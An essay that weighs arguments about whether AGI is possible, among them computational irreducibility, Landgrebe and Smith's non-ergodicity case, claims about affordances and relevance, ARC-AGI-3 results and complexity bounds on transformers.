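The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram describes an obstacle to prediction that would remain even if we could measure everything perfectly. His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In one, rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. Starting from a single black cell, we can work out any cell in the billionth row by comparing about 30 pairs of binary digits, without calculating the rows in between.

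Rule 30 looks just as simple. A cell's new colour depends on whether its left neighbour was black and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If exactly one of these two conditions holds, the cell turns black. With 1 for black, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon becomes so irregular that Wolfram expects no general shortcut. Finding the billionth row would then require computing the rows before it. He calls such processes computationally irreducible.

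Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that a predictor cannot in general work out what a system will do faster than the system does it. He bases this on a conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, a predictor is no more sophisticated than the system it studies. Wolfram's conclusion needs a further premise about speed, because two computers can run exactly the same programs even if one is a million times as fast. Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but Wolfram's principle does not prove this for weather, brains or markets.

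In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. Shown the first half of a new pattern, the network continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right, and small mistakes led to larger ones. Wolfram points out that an AI that ran the rule itself would predict everything correctly, though with more computation. His experiment is therefore evidence about the network's ability to skip steps, and a system that can write and run programs could run the rule instead.

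Irreducibility also matters less if we do not need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of automata into blocks and looked for rules that predict the blocks directly. They found such rules for examples in all of Wolfram's classes, and showed that a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable at a larger scale. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, and that science concentrates on them. An AI could find pockets that people have missed, though he denies that it could find enough to answer every scientific question.

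Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains that the future of some hypothetical systems would be unknowable even to the demon that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows a system's exact state and has unlimited time to make predictions. One can design a system whose motion carries out the steps of a computer program, so that predicting whether it will ever enter a certain region means solving the halting problem. This limit concerns predictions over an unlimited future, but a machine with a deadline needs to predict only a finite part of it.

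### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Unlike Wolfram and Heninger, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI itself is impossible. Their paper of October 2026 defends an argument from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are driven, meaning that a flow of energy keeps them out of equilibrium, and they are non-ergodic.
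3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, and not well enough to reproduce the behaviour they generate.
4. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

The formal argument centres on non-ergodic processes. Informally, these are processes whose long-run behaviour cannot be estimated from a sample of their past. Landgrebe and Smith use a different, formal definition, under which a process is non-ergodic if its average over time in a single history can differ from its average across all possible histories.

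They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with a dollar have about $131 on average, while a typical gambler has half a cent, and about 86% have lost money.

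Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of mathematics model it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. By replying this way, they concede that a system can be non-ergodic in the formal sense and still be modelled.

Non-ergodicity is not enough to prevent learning either. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and flips it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average across all possible histories is 50% heads, but the share of heads in any single history approaches either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic by the formal definition. A learner can still identify the coin after about ten flips and predict most of the rest. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need the informal and much stronger claim that the past of a complex system is no guide to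 its future, which their definition does not establish.

Landgrebe and Smith connect the definition to machine learning through the assumption that a system will face the same distribution of cases in use as in training. If the distribution changes, good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. This is true, but the size of the change matters. As with Majumdar's definition of AGI, a system can fail on every new case and still do well overall if new cases are rare. To show that machines must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a large share of situations are new in ways that earlier experience does not help with.

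### Three objections and their answers

Some defenders of AGI cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. These theorems do not prove that AGI is possible because, as Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out, they apply only to a fixed function on a bounded range and do not guarantee that training will find the right network. Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that human behaviour is a fixed function. But a fixed function can produce changing behaviour if its input includes the past. For example, the rule "predict whichever side of the coin has come up more often" is fixed, but its predictions can change as the coin is tossed more times. Changing behaviour therefore does not prove that AGI is impossible.

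A second objection relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. David Deutsch, who proposed the principle in 1985, meant a quantum computer. If brains are finite physical systems, such a computer could simulate one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need equations and measurements that nobody can obtain. Their reply is reasonable as an answer to anyone who expects engineers to copy a brain atom by atom.

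They also say that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This answer is much weaker. By their own account, the brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so an exact simulation that received the same kinds of signals would have the same ability, even if it could not forecast its surroundings.

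The third objection is that AI systems already do well on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the models had been trained on them. On a newer test with unpublished software, leading models initially scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks were also harder.

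The audit also found that some of the flawed tests rejected solutions that worked, which made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests do not prove that machines lack general intelligence. But they predict that tests with new material will support their view, because machines will not cope with sequences absent from their training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, The Wall Street Journal reported. This counts heavily against the prediction, since no training data contained the proof. It does not settle the wider dispute, however, because mathematics is not an open environment like a street or a conversation.

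### Practical and logical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied to Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He says the claim that mathematics cannot model complex systems could mean either that nobody currently knows how to do it or that no method could ever exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence supports only the first.

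Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that it is impossible for mathematical reasons, as an algorithm for the halting problem is. But Turing proved that such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction, and they offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They say that modelling these systems would take a mathematical advance greater than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that nobody before calculus could have foreseen it either. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems, cited by Landgrebe and Smith, that rejects the view that such systems can never be understood.

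Rapaport's other objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to build human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies a system's inner workings, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. He also argues that people vary widely in intelligence, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

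Every model leaves things out, and Rapaport argues that these omissions often make it useful. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek: a balloonist who knew the position of every atom of gas in the balloon would have far more information than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure, but most of it would be a distraction. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which does not rule out getting there by rocket.

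Landgrebe and Smith argue against approximate models in their book, writing that the results of approximating a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to suggest that complete models are in NP, but the passage is about the growth of errors, not of computing time. This is the argument from chaos again, which works against a forecaster who makes one prediction and then waits, but less well against an agent that keeps observing the system.

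Rapaport shows that the impossibility claim is unproved, but not that partial models will be good enough for AGI. Some of his suggestions, such as combining neural networks with hand-written rules for common sense, were proposals for research. The 2026 paper also accepts that partial models of complex systems exist, and gives the example of language models that produce mostly correct syntax. How much a machine can do with partial models is still disputed, and is a question for experiment.

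### Acting without exact prediction

Pinball players can perform well without predicting the ball's path far ahead. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. In the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader quotes a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. If so, being unable to predict more than 12 bounces doesn't usefully limit a player's score.

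Feedback can also control a process that nobody could predict for long. Suppose a machine is balancing an object whose position error starts at a millimetre and doubles every second. Without correction, the formula gives an error of about a kilometre after 20 seconds. If the machine measures the position every second and brings the error back to a millimetre, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres. In general, an agent that makes a correction after every interval τ keeps the error below

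δ × e^(λτ),

however long it continues. It does not need a long horizon, only one longer than the time between corrections, and enough force to make them.

According to the same LessWrong discussion, speed, accurate prediction and force can substitute for one another. For example, fast but fairly simple controllers confine the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, predictably upright. A reader argued in a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that a well-designed AI would look for plans that do not depend on unpredictable events.

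These methods fail when an action cannot be corrected and its effects appear only after the prediction horizon. A government that builds a dam or releases a new species cannot adjust the decision every second. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence therefore helps less with long-term planning than with short-term tasks. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may have been selected for other qualities, such as charisma, and that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world also takes intelligence. The Swedish data are weak evidence for a ceiling on the benefits of intelligence, but chaos is a reason to expect extra intelligence to help less with some long-term decisions.

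### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of whether a machine can act well in a complex environment, because companies and regulators record what happens. Traffic consists of people, weather and machines that affect one another, and Landgrebe and Smith's book treats it as an environment that mathematical models cannot adequately describe. According to Rapaport, they say driverless cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which is unattainable in complex systems. Rapaport answers that the cars only need to be at least as safe as human drivers, and that the total number of serious accidents matters more than whether machines have some new kinds of accident.

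By this standard the cars are doing well. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) on an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in November, according to the article.

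Feedback helps explain how this is possible. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road can stop within about two seconds of braking. It therefore has to predict what nearby people and vehicles might do over the next few seconds, and it can revise those predictions many times during that time. It does not need to forecast the traffic an hour ahead. When its predictions are uncertain, it can slow down to gain more time to react.

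Waymo's record on freeways is less encouraging. Fortune reported that several Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. According to Fortune, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

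The closures illustrate Landgrebe and Smith's claim that conditions in use will differ from those in training. A low average crash rate can hide failures in unusual situations, because these make up few of the miles driven. Cars that share software may also share its flaws, so a situation that would confuse one human driver in a hundred could confuse a whole fleet.

The crash figures show that a machine can drive more safely than people without an exact model of traffic, which contradicts the claim that it needs mathematically proven reliability to do so. They do not establish general intelligence, since driving is one skill and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. The freeway closures show that such a machine can still fail when the road changes in an unusual way, but the failures do not show that the problem is insoluble.

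## Whether open-ended possibilities can be represented at all

Engineers could in principle have listed freeway closures among the things that might happen to a driverless car, but Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no such list can exist for much of what intelligent beings do. In their view, the problem is that nobody can write down the possibilities for a machine to search, not that the search would take too long. They conclude that no algorithm can achieve full AGI, even one that controls a robot. Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion from the limits of modelling.

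### Uses that nobody can list

The argument is about affordances, the uses or actions that an object or situation offers to a particular agent. An engine block, for example, can hold down papers, serve as the chassis of a tractor, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues call such uses indefinite rather than infinite, because nobody can list them all in advance and new ones appear as people's goals, skills and surroundings change. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. An engine block can be heavy enough to hold down papers without having a corner sharp enough to crack coconuts.

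People find new uses for objects when they improvise, for example by plugging a leaky ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape. Roli and colleagues say organisms can do this because they have goals of their own. A living thing constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, so some things are good for it and others bad. They think even bacteria can find new opportunities this way, though in a much more limited way than people can.

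A program, by contrast, works with what they call a predefined ontology, a set of objects, properties and operations that its designers chose. It can combine these as a child combines LEGO bricks, perhaps without limit. But if the child also has sticky tape and a cutter, no list of bricks and joints covers everything the child could make. Roli and colleagues conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", because a program can find only what its ontology already implies.

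### The frame problem and relevance

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem. A robot that reasons in logic needs to know what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If 100 facts describe a room and each of 20 actions changes two of them, the programmer needs 40 statements about changes and 1,960 about things that stay the same. Logicians later found compact ways to say that facts persist unless something changes them. Philosophers took up the wider question of how an agent knows what to consider. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that pulling out the wagon carrying the battery won't change the colour of the walls. An improved robot checks every fact for relevance first, but its bomb explodes before it has finished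 setting aside the irrelevant ones.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, build on this wider version. They distinguish small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, from the large world in which organisms live. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to define the problem by picking out the relevant features of its situation. They call this relevance realization and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it, because relevant features share no property that a program could use to define them. A program could search for the right features, but it would first have to decide where to search, which is itself a problem of relevance, and so on without end. Rules of thumb do not stop the regress, because the agent still has to recognise which rule suits the situation. In July 2026 Jaeger still described the ability to judge which problems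 are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

### Listing and finding

The lack of a complete list does not imply that an algorithm cannot find the items. A short program could print every possible page of 3,000 characters. Those pages would include a description of every use of a screwdriver that anybody will ever think of and can explain in that space. The program would be useless, since nearly every page would be nonsense, but it shows that the difficulty is recognising good uses, not representing them.

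No algorithm can list every set. For example, no program can list all the programs that run forever and no others, because such a list would solve the halting problem. Roli and colleagues do not prove that the uses of a screwdriver form a set of this kind. Even if the uses do form such a set, a machine could still find many of them, just as a programmer can easily identify many programs that never stop. People cannot list all the uses either, so to match people, a machine only has to find new uses about as well as they do.

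One use of an object does not imply another, but a machine can infer new uses from the properties that make them possible. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. The program would not need to be told that an engine block can serve as a nutcracker, and the same general knowledge would also lead it to use an anvil or a kerb.

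In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger show how much a program can do with a fixed set of parts. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It combines simple operations into small programs and searches for the ones that best compress the examples in a puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to infer a visual rule from a few examples. The score is low, but AlexNot constructed the rules itself and used only about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

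Roli and colleagues have a better objection, about how the search would proceed. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving around at random, it might discover that the block has a hard, sharp corner. They ask how it would know that this matters and that the block's ability to move left does not. If the task takes several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot has to rely on luck.

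Suppose the task takes five steps and the robot has 1,000 options at each. It needs at most 5,000 attempts if it can tell after each step whether it chose correctly, but it may need 10¹⁵ if it finds out only at the end. The objection is therefore serious for blind search, but like Lighthill's, it is about how much searching is needed, and it applies to animals too. People shorten the search by using what they already know about hard edges and brittle shells, and a robot with a good world model could do the same.

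### What a fixed representation leaves out

Roli and colleagues argue that even neural networks, which form features that nobody specified, are confined to a predefined ontology. They say this ontology is implicit in the variables that make up the data, the constraints of the learning algorithm and the score that the designers set it to maximise.

Every learning system starts with something fixed, but how much this rules out depends on how basic the fixed elements are. Roli and colleagues themselves describe a riddle that equates strings of digits with small numbers. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits' shapes, so 8096 would equal 5. A program that receives only the numerical values has no direct way to detect the loops, but one that receives a picture of the digits could discover them without being told what a loop is. Similarly, a vocabulary of whole LEGO bricks cannot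 describe the results of cutting and taping them, but a vocabulary that describes the plastic as millions of tiny cubes can.

An ontology built from elements this basic excludes very little. There are 2^1,000,000 possible black-and-white images with a million pixels, including a recognisable picture of every object anyone will ever invent. If an idea counts as predefined whenever a system's basic elements could express it, then human ideas are predefined too, because the signals that nerve cells carry can express them.

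The answer is more convincing when the fixed elements actually leave something out. A robot with a camera but no sense of smell may be unable to tell a bowl of petrol from a bowl of water. People extend their senses with instruments such as radio receivers, so a machine that could neither build nor ask for new instruments would be less flexible than people. The training score also matters, because a network is unlikely to learn a distinction that never affects its score.

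The objection is strongest against closed simulations. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, these programs can evolve to exploit "new" food sources, but only because the programmers made those things edible. Roli and colleagues add that such simulations always seem to stop at a certain level of complexity. This is evidence that open-ended evolution is hard to program, but it does not show that fixed rules are the cause, since natural evolution also takes place under fixed physical laws. Roli and colleagues deny that those laws entail what evolution will produce, but a program that takes in data from the world also produces results that its code alone does not entail.

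Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, use Kolmogorov complexity to state a similar limit. If a deterministic system receives no outside input, its program, starting state and number of steps taken fully describe its present state. If the program and starting state take a million bits, then even after 10¹⁸ steps the complexity of its state can exceed that by only about 60 bits, plus a constant, so the system can rearrange information but add almost none. Hegelich and colleagues say that physical systems are fixed in the same sense, so the limit gives brains no advantage over computers. The calculation also does not limit a robot that keeps receiving new data through its sensors.

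### Goals of one's own

Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms are limited because they do not want anything. They also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on its own internal history. That claim is wrong about systems with memory. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* pointed out that language models carry their history in the weights they learned during training and in the text of the current session.

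The first claim is harder to dismiss, because engineers do choose what their systems train for. But the robot with the coconut already has a goal, and it is unclear why its search should go worse because an engineer supplied that goal. A plumber hired to repair somebody else's ceiling can still improvise. Having its own goals would matter if a machine had to decide without guidance what was worth doing, but that is a different ability from finding new ways to do it.

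Jaeger and colleagues' answer to the regress also relies partly on intrinsic goals. They argue that an organism can tell what is relevant because it has to keep itself alive. But evolution gave organisms their basic needs and senses, so no organism found these by searching through alternatives. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in a straight line for longer when the concentration of food is rising, without first working out that food concentration is relevant. Engineers can give a machine starting assumptions too, and training can refine them, so the regress can stop in a machine as well.

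Jaeger would deny that this amounts to agency, since he argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) that artificial agents are not proper agents and won't become so. But Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their account explains living things better than an algorithmic one does. That could be a good reason for biologists to accept it, but it would not show that an artificial system's flexibility is limited, because flexibility depends on how well a system performs, not on whether it is alive.

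### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can create any explanation that anything can create. If his Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is right, a universal computer could simulate a person, so with the right program it could create any explanation and have any idea that a person can. On this view, only speed and memory limit what such a program can understand, and better hardware can supply more of both.

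Jaeger and colleagues reject the premise. They say that physical processes are generally not discrete, and are rarely deterministic in the way algorithms are. They also say that simulating a process does not make it a computation, and that people who think otherwise confuse a model with the thing it represents. For AGI, however, a simulation may be enough. Although a simulated storm produces no actual rain, a simulated calculator that multiplies 7 by 8 gives the real answer. Thinking of a use for an engine block is more like calculating, because the result is information that somebody can act on.

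Deutsch's claim that people can create every possible explanation is a conjecture, like the principle itself. He also makes an exception for speed and memory, which leaves room for every argument from intractability. Deutsch thought that nobody knew how to write a program that creates explanations, and that finding out would require a breakthrough in philosophy. His argument gives a reason to think that AGI is possible, but doesn't estimate how much computation it needs.

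### Games with unknown rules

If algorithms cannot form new categories, they should do badly in worlds whose rules are new to them. ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general reasoning, tests performance in such worlds. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation keeps some of the games hidden so that AI developers cannot train their models on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game, though not every person necessarily solved all of them.

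AI systems' scores rose from near zero to near perfect in about half a year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 1% for both models in the spring. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, the foundation's article on GPT-6 Astra and, for the standard scores in November, Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup, where listed separately | Highest score listed |
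|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other setup used for the GPT models, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Human players also remember their recent thinking, so the higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people.

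GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns during the games without changing its network. It tests guesses about the rules with short series of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card.

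These results contradict the claim that programs cannot create useful new representations or work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar setting. The failures in the spring did not show that the task was impossible, but one success can refute a claim that no algorithm can do something, provided it is at the same task. ARC-AGI-3, however, is a small world in Jaeger and colleagues' sense, because a programmer wrote every rule and there is always a goal to find. The games also rely only on basic concepts that people share, and the models may have learned from many similar games. Roli and colleagues could say that the solutions were all implicit in the models' ontology, but if they say this about every possible success, their claim no longer predicts anything about what machines can do.

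Their comments on mathematics can also be tested. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch, and say that such insights are not algorithmic. But an Anthropic model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, so either a program can have such an insight or significant discoveries do not require one.

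A better test of improvisation would ask a robot to fix a leaking pipe in an unfamiliar kitchen, using whatever was in the cupboards. The robot would have to notice physical properties that nobody had labelled, and its mistakes could make the leak worse. High scores on screen-based games are weak evidence of how well the robot would do this.

### Training for unfamiliar worlds

Researchers on open-ended learning try to make agents more adaptable by giving them continually changing challenges. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that searches for combinations of environment and opponent in which an agent does much worse than it could. The agent trains on these, and the method then searches for new weaknesses. In a racing game, the tracks became harder as training went on, with many sharp turns. Samvelyan then tested the agents on Formula 1 circuits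 they had not trained on.

The designers still decided what could count as a track, so Roli and colleagues' criticism of Avida applies here too. An agent trained this way may cope with any arrangement of bends but fail when a tree falls across the road. Samvelyan also searched for situations that a leading football-playing agent handled badly and found several kinds, including some involving the offside rule. Training on varied challenges can widen the range of situations an agent handles, but it does not guarantee that the agent will handle the next one it meets.

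ARC Prize plans to release a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. It should therefore come closer than ARC-AGI-3 to testing what Roli and colleagues say algorithms cannot do.

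## What today's language models can and cannot compute

Theorems about transformers are more precise than theorems about intelligence in general, but they apply to only one network design. They specify which problems a transformer can solve and how that changes when a language model is allowed to write out its reasoning.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model combines information from different positions in the text, a step called attention, and then does a separate calculation at each position. After the last layer, it outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

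The amount of computation a language model does in one pass does not depend on how hard the question is. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) counted the operations that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performs on a 17-token prompt. The total was always 109,243,372,873, or about 6.4 billion per token, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or asked for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve.

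A longer prompt increases the total computation, but the model does the extra work in parallel. The number of layers sets the length of the longest chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before, and that number is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of a million.

### What one pass can compute

Theorists compare a single pass through a language model to a circuit, a network of simple gates that signals pass through once. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A NOT gate reverses its input, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when, as the input gets longer, the depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially.

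William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass of a transformer stays within TC⁰. They assume that the model stores numbers with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. A transformer with d layers then becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)d,

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds up a list of numbers. The length of the prompt does not appear in the formula.

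Tracking the ball in a shell game is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and the prompt lists a series of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A person who takes the swaps in order only has to remember where the ball is. A circuit can work faster by merging each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, which halves the list, and repeating this until a single rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so the required depth grows slowly with the number of swaps. The game is an example of simulating a finite automaton, which is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Merrill and Sabharwal also list two other problems that are probably outside TC⁰, which are deciding whether a network of one-way streets connects two points and solving linear equations.

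Nobody has proved that any of these problems is outside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that even whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question. The theorem also doesn't give an input length at which a particular model must fail. If each round of merging took five layers, a model with 100 layers could follow a million swaps in one pass.

### Writing out the steps

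The shell game becomes easy if the model can write down intermediate steps. It writes the ball's position after the first swap, and each later pass needs only the latest position and the next swap. Researchers call such a record a chain of thought, and companies train "reasoning models" to produce long ones before they answer.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps. The table combines its results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

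| Steps written for a prompt of n tokens | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still at most those in TC⁰ |
| About n | All finite automata, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that an algorithm can solve |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result about P by having the model simulate a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The model writes a token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. The model has no tape, so it must use these tokens to find the symbol under the head. It adds up the past moves to find where the head is, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. For example, if the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right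 and left, it is now at cell 1, where it last wrote in step 2, so the model looks up the token for step 2. Conversely, each pass of the model takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes cannot solve anything outside P.

A transformer can therefore solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if it writes out enough steps. The proof uses idealised attention and a slightly modified network, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist. Writing the steps can also take a lot of computation. The method for one-way streets takes about n² steps, or 100 million for a street network that fills 10,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for polynomially many passes will often be impractical.

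### The argument from cost per response

Sikka and Sikka draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the fixed amount of computation per pass. They estimate that processing N tokens takes about N² × d steps, where d is the number of values that represent each token. Their theorem is that a model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

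No system can complete a task that needs a trillion operations by performing only a billion. But N² × d measures the computation in one pass, and a response can take many thousands of passes. The total computation grows with the length of the response, so its only fixed limit is the one the model's operators set.

Their examples don't support the theorem either. They claim that a model cannot list all strings of k symbols, or even count them. Listing the strings takes exponential time on any computer, because the answer is exponentially long, but counting them is easy. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits. Another example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which takes n³ multiplications by the method taught in schools. But the two tables fill at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The school method is not the fastest anyway. Aaronson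 (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent cannot check another's work on such tasks, since checking would take at least as much computation as doing them. This is false for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. To test whether A × B = C, a checker can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, each test reveals the error with a probability of at least 1/2, so the chance that 20 tests all miss it is less than one in a million. Sikka and Sikka also say that confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but exact solvers for the travelling salesman problem do not try every route.

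They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that a single reasoning step may itself be too complex for a single pass. But by the theorem about P, every polynomial-time algorithm can be broken into steps that are small enough. The second is that companies allow far fewer tokens than many tasks require. This is a real constraint, but it is a matter of budget. They concede that several models working together can do more than one. A model that can run code can do even more, since a 200-token program can run for a trillion steps.

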